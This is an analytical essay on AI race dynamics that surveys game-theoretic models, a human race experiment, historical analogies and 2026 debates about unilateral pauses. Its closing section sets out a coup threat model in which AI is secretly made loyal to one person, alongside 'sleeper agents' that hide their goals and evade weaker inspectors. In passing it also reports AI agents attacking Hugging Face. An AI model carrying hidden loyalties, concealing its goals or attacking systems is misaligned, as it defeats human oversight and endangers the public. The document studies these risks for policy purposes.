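Decisiveness also affects whether it is dangerous for rivals to know how close they are. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut back on safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. Their example of close rivals is the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957, which surprised the American government. It then gave new priority to its delayed programme and launched a satellite four months later.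 Examples chosen to illustrate a theoretical model are weak evidence for it, but the question matters for AI because anyone can look up how the best American and Chinese systems compare.

The danger grows if the loser's experiments can also cause a disaster, because each state then controls only part of the risk and benefits less from its own caution.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states that learn more about a technology as time passes. Each must decide whether to deploy it now or wait until it is safer, and a disaster hurts both. At moderate enmity, the race is often most dangerous when the states are level. If enmity is high, however, the greatest danger can come from a state that is behind but still capable of winning. Waiting will probably mean defeat, so it deploys technology it doesn't yet understand. It can be more careful if it catches up,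 and it gives up if it falls far enough behind.

This complicates the case for extending America's lead over China. Chinese leaders could conclude from a longer lead that racing is hopeless, or that their only chance is to take more risks. The six to nine months that separated the best Chinese and American laboratories in late 2026 could plausibly have either effect.

Stafford and colleagues also find that safer technology can make a race more dangerous. In one of their examples, where enmity is fairly low, both states always deploy the most powerful version available if each such deployment carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. If the risk is slightly higher, the state that is behind can hold off. An improvement that cut the risk from 18% to 16% could therefore raise the overall chance of disaster, because it would tempt a cautious state to deploy. Larger improvements do reduce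 the danger.

### Does the most reckless player decide for everyone?

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) provides some of the strongest theoretical support for the argument about unscrupulous rivals. In its model, each player chooses how much to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful and so more likely to win, but beyond an unknown threshold it destroys everyone. Whether that happens depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions.

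A player that is more careful than the others gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer, so it does better by loosening its restrictions to match theirs. All the players end up equally reckless, however much their values differ. How reckless they become depends on the player that values winning most relative to survival.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that only the loosest restrictions matter. If every developer's system added some danger of its own, a careful developer would still do some good by holding back. In Polborn's model, a developer without competitors would choose a safer level, so competition makes the technology more dangerous.

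The models differ on how many competitors make a race most dangerous. Polborn finds that two are worse than many, because in a crowded field a small increase in power is less likely to decide who wins. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed. In Polborn's earlier model, safety reduces a player's power but costs no money, and adding competitors makes the race safer only if the newcomers are no more reckless than the existing players. A law that merged the AI companies into two might therefore help or harm, depending on which model is closer to the truth.

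Competing developers may sometimes hold back even without an agreement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady pace. Under some conditions, equally advanced firms both pause when their systems are only a little ahead of what is safe, but race when they are far ahead of it. Even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can, both could still race because each expects the other to.

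### When players copy the winners

In all these models, developers calculate their best strategy. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead uses evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whoever is doing better. Some players always develop AI safely, some never do, and others start safely and then copy their opponent's last move. Unsafe players move faster (1.5 times as fast in the main example) and avoid the cost of precautions, but they risk a setback that wipes out everything they have earned.

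The outcome depends mostly on how large the risk from cutting corners is. Two unsafe players finish 1.5 times as fast as two safe ones. If the race is short and the final prize is worth far more than any income along the way, the unsafe players earn more for their time unless the risk exceeds 33%. Above that level, both would be better off playing safe.

However, safe play spreads only when the risk exceeds 78%, not 33%. An unsafe player beats a safe one and takes the whole prize, while two players of the same kind share it. In a population with equal numbers of both kinds, unsafe players therefore win three times as much on average, before counting their extra speed and risk. Between 33% and 78%, players end up developing unsafely because they copy one another, even though all of them would do better if they all played safe. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone, and it grows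 when more than two developers compete.

In a short race, players who copy their opponents can't prevent unsafe development, because an opponent who starts unsafely can win before they respond. In a long race, the income along the way matters more, so players mostly develop safely if the risk of a setback is high enough, or if others are likely to find out about unsafe development and refuse the product. A widespread belief that powerful AI is only a year or two away could therefore by itself encourage developers to cut corners.

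The thresholds should not guide policy directly. When the risk is below 33%, Han and colleagues count unsafe development as the better outcome, because they measure welfare by what the players earn. Members of the public who might die in a disaster and would get little of the prize would want a much lower limit.

### An experiment with human players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a similar race for money. They recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific, and 340 finished. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 players, 44% of whom were South African and 11% Polish.

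Each player represented a company racing against one other company. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Two safe players earned 1 point each for the round, and two unsafe players earned 2 points each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

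The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything, including the prize. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player who lost the race faced no setback, however often they had played unsafe.

| Maximum risk | Players | Share of unsafe choices | Expected points each if both always play safe | Expected points each if both never do |
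|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 59 | 7 |

In the two riskier groups, pairs who always played safe could expect to earn far more than pairs who never did, yet players still chose the unsafe option more than half the time. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. A separate gambling task that measured each person's appetite for risk also failed to predict who would choose the unsafe option.

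The opponent's last move was a much better predictor of whether a player would play unsafe. The odds roughly doubled when the opponent had just played unsafe. This fits the incentives, since in the 60% group, someone who always played safe against an opponent who never did could expect only about 5 points.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, rejects a description often applied to the AI race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other side does, and that doesn't quite fit this experiment either. In the 60% group, a player who was unsafe in every round against an opponent who never was could expect about 49 points, less than the 59 from mutual safety. Mutual safety is still fragile in this game, because a player can do better by making a single unsafe move. Against an opponent who always plays safe, that move puts the player half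 a step ahead, which wins the race at very little risk.

The evidence is weaker for the finding in the study's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development. Players chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind than when they were ahead, though Fernández Domingos and Han show this only in a graph, without the percentages. They estimate that after a round in which both players had been safe, each extra step of lead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048, against the usual limit of 0.05), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out how players began the game. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, a lead did not make another one less likely. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so a new experiment is needed to confirm it.

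The experiment's larger limitation for judging the effect of competition is that every participant had a rival, so the results don't show how people would have behaved without one. The setback also hurt only the person who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, partly funded the work, but the failed predictions suggest that this did not influence the results much.

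AI models are not a good substitute for human players in this game. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran it with seven models in *Humans Are More Diverse* and found no common strategy. Models that could recite the rules often failed to keep track of the race or calculate what they stood to win, and presenting the same game differently could change their choices.

### One optimist is enough

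Reckless development can happen without rivalry. Suppose that five developers could each release the same system, and that a release by any one of them would do the damage. If each independently has a 20% chance of wrongly deciding to release it, the chance that all five hold back is 0.8^5, or about 33%. The chance that at least one releases it is therefore about 67%.

When any one of several actors can go ahead alone, the decision falls to whoever is least worried, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. That actor need not be greedy or malicious. Honest people may overestimate or underestimate a danger, and the one who goes ahead is likely to have underestimated it by an unusual amount. If each developer independently has a 20% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead, the chance that at least one does so is 67% with five developers and 89% with ten. To reduce that chance to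 20% for a group of five, each developer's chance of error would have to fall to about 4%.

By the same arithmetic, one careful developer can achieve little by holding back. Suppose four developers each have a 20% chance of wrongly going ahead, and a fifth, more careful developer has a 5% chance. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 61%, and it falls only to 59% if the careful developer leaves the field. This supports the premise that someone will build powerful AI whatever any one developer does, but not the further claim that the careful developer should build it too.

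Real developers don't judge independently, because they read the same research and hire one another's staff, so they probably share many errors. If all five always made the same mistake, the chance would stay at 20%. But rivalry increases the risk, because once one developer has gone ahead, the others have less reason to wait.

A developer can partly correct for the curse. If it wants to go ahead while equally well-informed rivals hold back, it should ask whether they have seen a danger it has missed. It should worry even more if a rival it considers reckless is holding back.

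### What the models leave out

In the race models, developers cut corners when safety makes them slower or their systems less powerful, when winning is worth much more than coming second, and when rivals are close enough for a small advantage to matter. Real companies also face lawsuits, customers and regulators, which can change all of these conditions.

Liability makes a disaster more expensive for whoever causes it. If the model of Armstrong and colleagues included a penalty for causing a disaster that was as large as the value of winning, a leader that is 0.2 ahead at an enmity of 1 would keep a safety of 0.7 instead of 0.2, and the chance of disaster would fall from 80% to 30%. The laggard would have much more to lose by overtaking, so the leader could take more care and still stay ahead. But a company can't pay more than it owns, and nobody could sue after a disaster that killed everyone,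 so liability should work best against moderate harms.

Reputation works in a similar way. Han and colleagues model it simply, as the chance that others find out about unsafe development, which matters mainly in long races. The human players were anonymous and had no customers to lose. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) accepts that safety may be profitable for companies if the market demands it or they fear costly regulation, but argues that fierce competition can distort this calculation.

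Many of the models also treat the progress of safety research as fixed. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race between two identical players, acknowledges this limitation and sketches an extension in which each player chooses how much to invest in safety. The more a player invests, the faster it learns to make its AI safe, though with diminishing returns. The extended model could include a careful developer that becomes better at safety than its rivals, as Anthropic says it is trying to do.

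Some safety work makes the product better, which is perhaps the most important thing that the model of Armstrong and colleagues leaves out. An AI system that reliably follows its users' instructions is both safer and more useful. If the same level of safety slowed developers only half as much in the model, a leader that was 0.2 ahead at an enmity of 1 could maintain twice as much safety. If safety didn't slow developers at all, they would have no reason to cut it.

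Other precautions will always cost money. A company that delays a release for three months of testing loses three months of sales, and one that refuses dangerous requests loses some paying customers. Competition is therefore likely to reward safety that customers notice and discourage precautions that mainly protect people who never use the product.

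## If a careful developer stops, does a less careful one take its place?

A developer that can't stay careful in a race can leave it, but whether leaving helps depends on what others do next. The argument for staying assumes that someone will build powerful AI whatever any one developer does, and that a less careful developer will replace a careful one that stops.

### What can happen when a developer stops

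Displacement occurs when a less careful developer replaces a careful one that has left the frontier. In the mildest case, the second-place company becomes the leader but acts as it would have anyway. Displacement does more harm if the rival gains the departed company's customers, staff and computing power.

A leading developer that stops can also slow the whole field, because rivals learn from its products and published research, and some train their own models on its answers. Rivals also spend heavily because they are afraid of falling behind, and they have less reason to do so once the leader stops.

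A developer that stops can persuade others to stop too. A company that gives up revenue because of a danger is more believable than one that only warns about it, and competitors that already wanted to slow down have one fewer rival to fear.

These effects can occur together. Suppose a careful developer is six months ahead of its only rival and stops for good. If the rival keeps up its speed, it catches up after six months and then leads. It has fully replaced the careful developer, but AI reaches every later stage six months later than it would have. If half the rival's speed came from copying the leader, catching up takes a year. Whether stopping helps overall depends on how much worse the new leader is and on what people do with the delay.

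If a single American company stops, the delay is likely to be short. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), the LessWrong user StanislavKrym quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If Anthropic stopped, OpenAI and Google would carry on, so it is almost certain that someone else will build powerful AI if any one company stops.

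If Anthropic stopped, the next companies in line would be OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which came just behind it in the Future of Life Institute's safety index and well ahead of xAI and DeepSeek. Losing Anthropic could still be serious, since FAR.AI found Google's safeguards far easier to break than Anthropic's.

If every American company stopped, the best remaining developers would be Chinese. They are six months behind, according to a comment under *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October 2026, scored 162 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. An American model had first passed that score on 23 April. Powerful AI would probably still arrive if American companies stopped, but later, and from developers with fewer chips.

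In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) rejects the idea that anything about the future of AI is inevitable. He argues that new technologies develop in whatever direction is profitable, and that regulation changes what is profitable. This is a good reason to doubt that governments are powerless. It is less useful to a company deciding whether to quit, because one company's exit changes the market little unless it prompts other companies or a legislature to act.

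### The bomb that Germany did not build

The German army began research on nuclear weapons in September 1939. In 1942 it concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war and gave up control of the project. German physicists kept trying to build a reactor but never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, reached full scale only after the German army had lost interest.

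Joseph Rotblat began researching the atomic bomb because he feared Germany might build one, and in early 1944 he moved to the Manhattan Project's laboratory at Los Alamos. He later recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, the project's director, say in March that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. When Rotblat learned late that year that the Germans had abandoned their bomb, he asked to leave and left on Christmas Eve.

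Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on the project. The first test took place less than seven months later, and American planes dropped two bombs on Japan in August 1945. Los Alamos employed thousands of people and could easily do without one physicist. Rotblat had little chance to persuade anyone, because security officers suspected him of spying and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was going. Most of them kept working after Germany surrendered in May 1945, although many had joined because they feared Germany.

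Rotblat was one employee, and the people who carried on were not obviously less scrupulous than he was, so his case is a poor guide to what happens when a whole company stops. The German bomb project is a better guide. If Britain and America had held back in 1942, Germany would almost certainly not have had a bomb before it lost the war. The Allies' fear of a German bomb was reasonable on the evidence they had, and underestimating Germany could have been catastrophic. AI developers know more about their rivals than the Allies knew about Germany, because companies release their models and anyone can test them, though outsiders can't be sure what a company has not released.

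The American project also helped another rival, the Soviet Union, build a bomb. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing work on fission. He guessed that the work had become secret weapons research and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who was spying for Moscow, later supplied details of the plutonium bomb, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949. Soviet physicists could have designed a bomb without Fuchs, but it would probably have taken them a year or two longer. If America had not built the bomb, the Soviet Union would have had no design to copy and less reason to hurry.

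AI companies offer imitators even more, since they sell access to their models. But unlike the Manhattan Project, they also compete for customers, so a rival would have commercial reasons to continue even if its government felt no threat.

### Germ weapons and gene splicing

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of US stocks, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons, opened for signature in April 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an outwardly civilian organisation founded in the years after the treaty.

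In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

Soviet leaders did not stop their germ weapons programme in response to American restraint. Scientists from the programme later said that many of their colleagues assumed the Americans were cheating too. The treaty included no inspections that could have shown otherwise. This case is harder to call displacement, because the Soviet Union had worked on germ weapons for decades before Nixon's decision and might have expanded its programme anyway.

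The United States gave up little when it renounced biological weapons in 1969, because it kept its nuclear weapons and its generals had never found much use for biological ones. A country that gave up frontier AI would lose a source of income, scientific progress and military strength, so it would take a much bigger risk in trusting its rival.

A pause by biologists in the same decade had more success. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a type of bacteria that lives in the human gut. Other scientists worried about what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to defer certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They had no legal power to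 stop anyone, but as far as anybody knows, researchers in open laboratories complied.

About 140 scientists, including some from the Soviet Union, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for experiments judged more dangerous. The American government issued its own guidelines in 1976.

Berg's decision to stop alone led within three years to a pause across an international field. But the conditions for a pause were unusually good. The researchers knew one another, published in the same journals and relied on a few public funders. They were giving up months of work and expected to resume it. Hardly any industry existed to object, since Genentech, the first major company built on the technique, was founded only in 1976.

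The pause also did not stop secret work. While Western biologists were discussing how to contain altered bacteria, Soviet leaders were building up Biopreparat, the programme that would use genetic engineering to make germs resistant to antibiotics. Opponents of a pause in AI can therefore point to Biopreparat when supporters cite Asilomar.

### Two companies refuse the Pentagon

In 2017 the US Department of Defense started Project Maven, which used AI to find people, vehicles and buildings in drone footage. Google supplied some of the software. After journalists revealed this in March 2018, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest and about a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

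Other companies took the work, and Palantir, a data analysis company with long-standing military and intelligence customers, became the main contractor. In 2024 it won another Maven contract worth up to $480 million. Google dropped its ban on weapons in February 2025, citing a global competition for leadership in AI and saying that "democracies should lead in AI development".

Of these historical cases, Maven is the clearest example of displacement. Google's exit may have delayed the project a little but didn't end it, and no major competitor gave up military work as a result. However, Google kept developing AI and only turned down one customer, which could hire other companies.

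Anthropic's dispute with the same department in 2026 involved a frontier model. According to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for autonomous weapons and surveillance. It insisted on being able to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that kill without human involvement.

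On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, announced that he would label the company a supply chain risk, a designation meant to keep out suppliers that could expose military systems to sabotage.

OpenAI announced within hours that it would supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. It agreed to let the military use them for all lawful purposes, but said the agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. Critics objected that these limits relied on existing law, which the government interprets. A few days later OpenAI added more explicit wording on the surveillance of Americans, and Altman admitted that the company should not have rushed the deal. xAI also supplies the military.

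Anthropic went to court and has had mixed results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that she found no meaningful threat to national security in its products and called the designation "unlawful retaliation". Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026) explains that Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, but that the government could not order other agencies to cut ties or forbid military contractors to do unrelated business with Anthropic.

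In September, Anthropic lost a case it had brought before the federal appeals court in Washington, which Fortune's *Judge* (2026) describes as separate and narrower. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court found "ample support" for the label, that one judge dissented, and that Anthropic was considering its next step. Anthropic therefore has a ruling against the wider campaign but still has the label, and the Pentagon would not have to buy from it even without the label.

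The Pentagon replaced Anthropic almost at once, mainly with OpenAI, which ranks just behind Anthropic on safety and felt obliged to claim similar limits. Anthropic's public refusal probably contributed to both that claim and the changes to OpenAI's contract. Outsiders can't check whether the limits hold in classified work.

Like Google, Anthropic kept developing AI, so its case doesn't show who would take over if it stopped building frontier models. But a company that refuses a contract can lose more than the contract. Other companies will have noticed that Anthropic faced a government blacklist and that Google, in 2018, did not.

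### The case against stopping alone

In autumn 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander published "Against SURA", which started a long argument among people who all think AI could kill everyone. SURA is his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his definition, under which AI companies that worry about safety must stop even if the race continues without them. Their worried employees must resign, including those who work on safety. A country that recognises the danger must restrict AI even if China does not. Alexander objects that SURA has "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

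Alexander supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but thinks it probably won't happen. He calls the alternatives Plan C, and they include the plan that Buterin criticises. Under that plan, careful companies would build up a lead and use it to work on alignment, which means getting an AI to share human values. They would agree among themselves to pause just before AI became dangerously capable, then release the resulting system at the last moment before the less careful companies caught up.

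Stopping now would make this impossible, because a company that has left the frontier has no lead to use. The loss matters most if the race is close at the end. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader takes more precautions when its lead is larger, so a careful company that drops out may leave several careless ones level with each other and under pressure to neglect safety. Alexander concludes that SURA gives up much of the chance that Plan C will work in return for a somewhat better chance of Plan A, and he suspects it doesn't even help Plan A.

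Some critics have taken Alexander to prefer racing. In a later reply, which Pace (2026) quotes at length in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander says that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. He disagrees with his critics about what to do if both fail, and compares SURA to a country that gives up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. Pace replies with other comparisons, mostly about whether it is right to join such a race at all.

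Plan C's strategic weakness is that the lead is likely to be small. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead to spend when the time comes. The leading American companies would have longer if they paused together, but Amodei estimates that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. They would also have to agree to pause, and Plan C exists mainly because such agreements are difficult.

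Even a year may be too short. Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, says in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If so, holding the lead would help only by gaining time for an international agreement. But if the remaining safety problems need only a few months of concentrated work, the lead is very valuable. Nobody has shown which is the case.

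Trying to build a lead can also bring dangerous AI closer for everyone, because each advance gives rivals something to imitate and investors a reason to fund the imitation. Stopping has the opposite effect. A lead may not be worth having if the developer got it only by speeding up the whole race.

### A pause that ends if nobody follows

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks Alexander argued against too weak a version of a unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Irving describes a company that announces it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps also its smaller experiments aimed at more capable models. The company keeps its researchers and moves them to alignment and product work. If its pause doesn't lead others to pause, it resumes training.

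A company that pauses but keeps its staff, customers and computers loses only the time it spent waiting, and it can use that time to do some safety research. This answers much of the objection that a less careful developer would take its place. The company can also define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is far easier than finding a definition that suits every competitor.

A careful company has more reason to pause if it can resume when others don't follow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of disaster is 20% if the company carries on, 25% if it quits for good and nobody follows, and 10% if its example leads to a general pause. Quitting for good then reduces the danger only if the chance that others follow is above one in three. If the company can resume, and a failed pause leaves the chance of disaster at 21%, pausing reduces the danger as long as the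 chance that others follow is above about one in eleven.

Irving also disputes Alexander's view that getting companies to promise "we will stop if they stop" must be easier than getting one of them to stop outright. To keep such a promise, a company has to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals have really stopped or soon will. Irving doubts that companies tend to act on such evidence.

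The same difficulty affects the end of Irving's pause. A rival might spend the two months praising the idea, slowing one project and continuing another. The company would then have to decide whether anyone had followed its example, and its employees and investors would press it to say no. Rivals that expect it to resume soon can also wait. Irving's plan makes stopping easier, but a pause that everyone knows to be temporary is a weaker signal than a permanent sacrifice, so it is less likely to persuade them.

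Anthropic has tried something a little like it. In the November 2026 passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says the company delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He calls the delay "very substantial" given how close the race is. A commenter under the post says Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

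The delay is a weak test of Irving's plan because Amodei did not make it conditional on what rivals do. It also began before the public heard of it, and by early December others had had little time to follow. But it counts against the idea that a frontier company can't slow down at all unless others do too. The six-week delay is about a quarter of the six months by which the best Chinese model trailed in October.

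Mo Abu Baker similarly argues in a LessWrong post that American companies could slow down for a month without risking their lead over China. A country could also pause conditionally. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing.

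China might respond to an American pause by racing into the lead. It might also slow down, because it would have less reason to hurry or because its laboratories would have no new American models to learn from. The second reason is plausible because Chinese laboratories copy American models, but even a slower China would narrow the gap while the United States was stopped. An early pause can therefore lead to a tighter race later, when the systems available to study are more dangerous and extra months would be more useful.

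Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, shares this worry. He works at Anthropic but writes for himself, and thinks a wiser civilisation would build AI with a good deal of restraint. He warns that restraint can backfire if it unwisely gives ground to authoritarian regimes, or if a clumsy attempt produces a political backlash and no gain in safety. He also points out that new methods are harder to monitor than computer chips, and as methods improve, any computing power that escapes a restriction becomes more dangerous. These are stronger objections to stopping for years than to trying Irving's plan, because a short conditional pause is less exposed to them.

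### Do public resignations work?

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, agrees with Alexander that a global pause may fail and that the world should prepare for that, which he considers Alexander's strongest point. But he doesn't think every worried person has to work on both plans, and he thinks reasonable versions of SURA would probably help even Plan C. He also claims that quitting a major laboratory and raising the alarm "obviously works".

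The most prominent recent example is Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher who resigned from Anthropic over the argument that a careful company must build AI before a careless one does. He announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026, writing that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic and that neither was acting responsibly. He said people at Anthropic understood the stakes but raced anyway because "they believe no one else will act responsibly".

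Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Within hours, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was right. He added that the company did not yet have a plan, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). His personal estimate of the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade was more than 10%.

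On 9 September Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. On the 12th Amodei published his first essay on pacing the frontier. Mok (2026) reports in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* that Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, Altman agreed at half past twelve, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct that evening. Musk had kept out of earlier calls for a slowdown. On the 13th Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

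Several of these events had other causes, so they support Mowshowitz's claim less strongly than they appear to. In the technology blog post *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) notes that Sanders had been drafting his bill before Coxon resigned. The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) likewise describes industry calls for a coordinated slowdown and recent legislative efforts to suspend AI progress.

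Amodei wrote that he had changed his mind "over the last few months", as AI began to advance much faster. His essay committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. A company could hardly arrange that in the four days after Coxon's resignation, so at least part of the plan was probably older. Coxon may have affected when Amodei published the essay, or how many people paid attention to it. Musk, Altman and Hassabis were responding to Amodei's essay, so any influence Coxon had on them was probably indirect.

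Before Coxon's resignation, Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken second place to products, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026. By paddo's figures, their announcements reached about 6 million and 1 million people, against 169 million for Coxon's within five days. Neither led to anything like the events of that September, so a public resignation doesn't always have that effect.

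Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, attributes the difference to timing. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and AI had made startling progress in mathematics, so people outside the industry were ready to listen. There was also some planning. According to paddo, the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the posts, and Lambert suspects that Coxon had asked advocacy groups to spread the word. Lambert thinks Coxon was sincere and that nobody expected the response. The decisive factor, according to paddo, was that senior people still working at the companies agreed with Coxon.

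The resignation could still have mattered under any of these explanations. Without it, Hubinger would have had nothing to reply to that night, and the public argument would probably have been quieter and come later. The resignation did affect public attention, but that is a much smaller claim than saying Coxon caused the industry's leaders to favour a slowdown.

The effect on what companies do is smaller still. Coxon had suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities, but Amodei's essay, as paddo points out, states that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Agreeing with the essay also required little sacrifice from Amodei or his rivals. Karpf observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed slowing down. Anthropic's later six-week delay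 did involve some sacrifice, but Amodei attributes the delay to a decision to require better alignment and security.

Coxon's departure probably did little harm by the standard Alexander cares about. He helped make models more capable, and Anthropic had employed him for a few months at most, so his leaving did not weaken its safety work. If Hubinger's whole team had resigned with him, the warning would have been stronger, but Anthropic would have kept training models with fewer people to check them.

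## How much does it matter who controls powerful AI?

A careless developer overtaking a careful one is a disaster only if the difference between them changes how powerful AI affects the world. Some researchers think those effects will depend almost entirely on the character of whoever controls the AI. Others think nobody will be able to control it, so it makes no difference who builds it.

### Rulers who need nobody's help

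On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. Commanders later testified that he had ordered them to drag the lawmakers out. The soldiers held back, the lawmakers voted against martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. He failed because he needed hundreds of people to do something illegal and too few were willing.

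A ruler doesn't need everyone to obey, however. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The government jailed him and sent in the army under other commanders, and soldiers killed at least several hundred people.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could free rulers from this dependence. Their report comes from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI.

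1. AI becomes better than the best human experts at designing weapons, hacking and planning, and can control robots that replace soldiers and manual workers.
2. Armies, governments and AI companies replace their staff with it, partly because their rivals do.
3. The AI obeys whoever heads the institution, or secretly obeys somebody else.
4. That person gives an illegal order, and nobody refuses.
5. Strikes and protests fail because AI does the strikers' work. The new ruler can eventually replace even the allies who helped with the coup.

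The third step could happen even though the public would want military AI to obey the law. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces and can demand that military systems follow the commander's orders. Engineers would also struggle to specify what a robot should do when a president and a court disagree about what the law is. In a war, a government might deploy the robots before anyone had settled that question.

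A company's chief executive could do something similar in secret. After replacing the engineers with obedient AI, the executive could tell it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to the executive. Each generation would build the same loyalty into the next, and eventually armies would be buying these models. Forethought notes that researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goals until they can act on them. Today's sleeper agents are crude and easy to find, but an inspector with weaker AI than the company might miss a more sophisticated one.

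Forethought estimates that if AI became as efficient as the human brain by 2030, one project might be able to run 1 to 10 billion copies. Each copy could work day and night, about five times a person's working hours, so together they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people.

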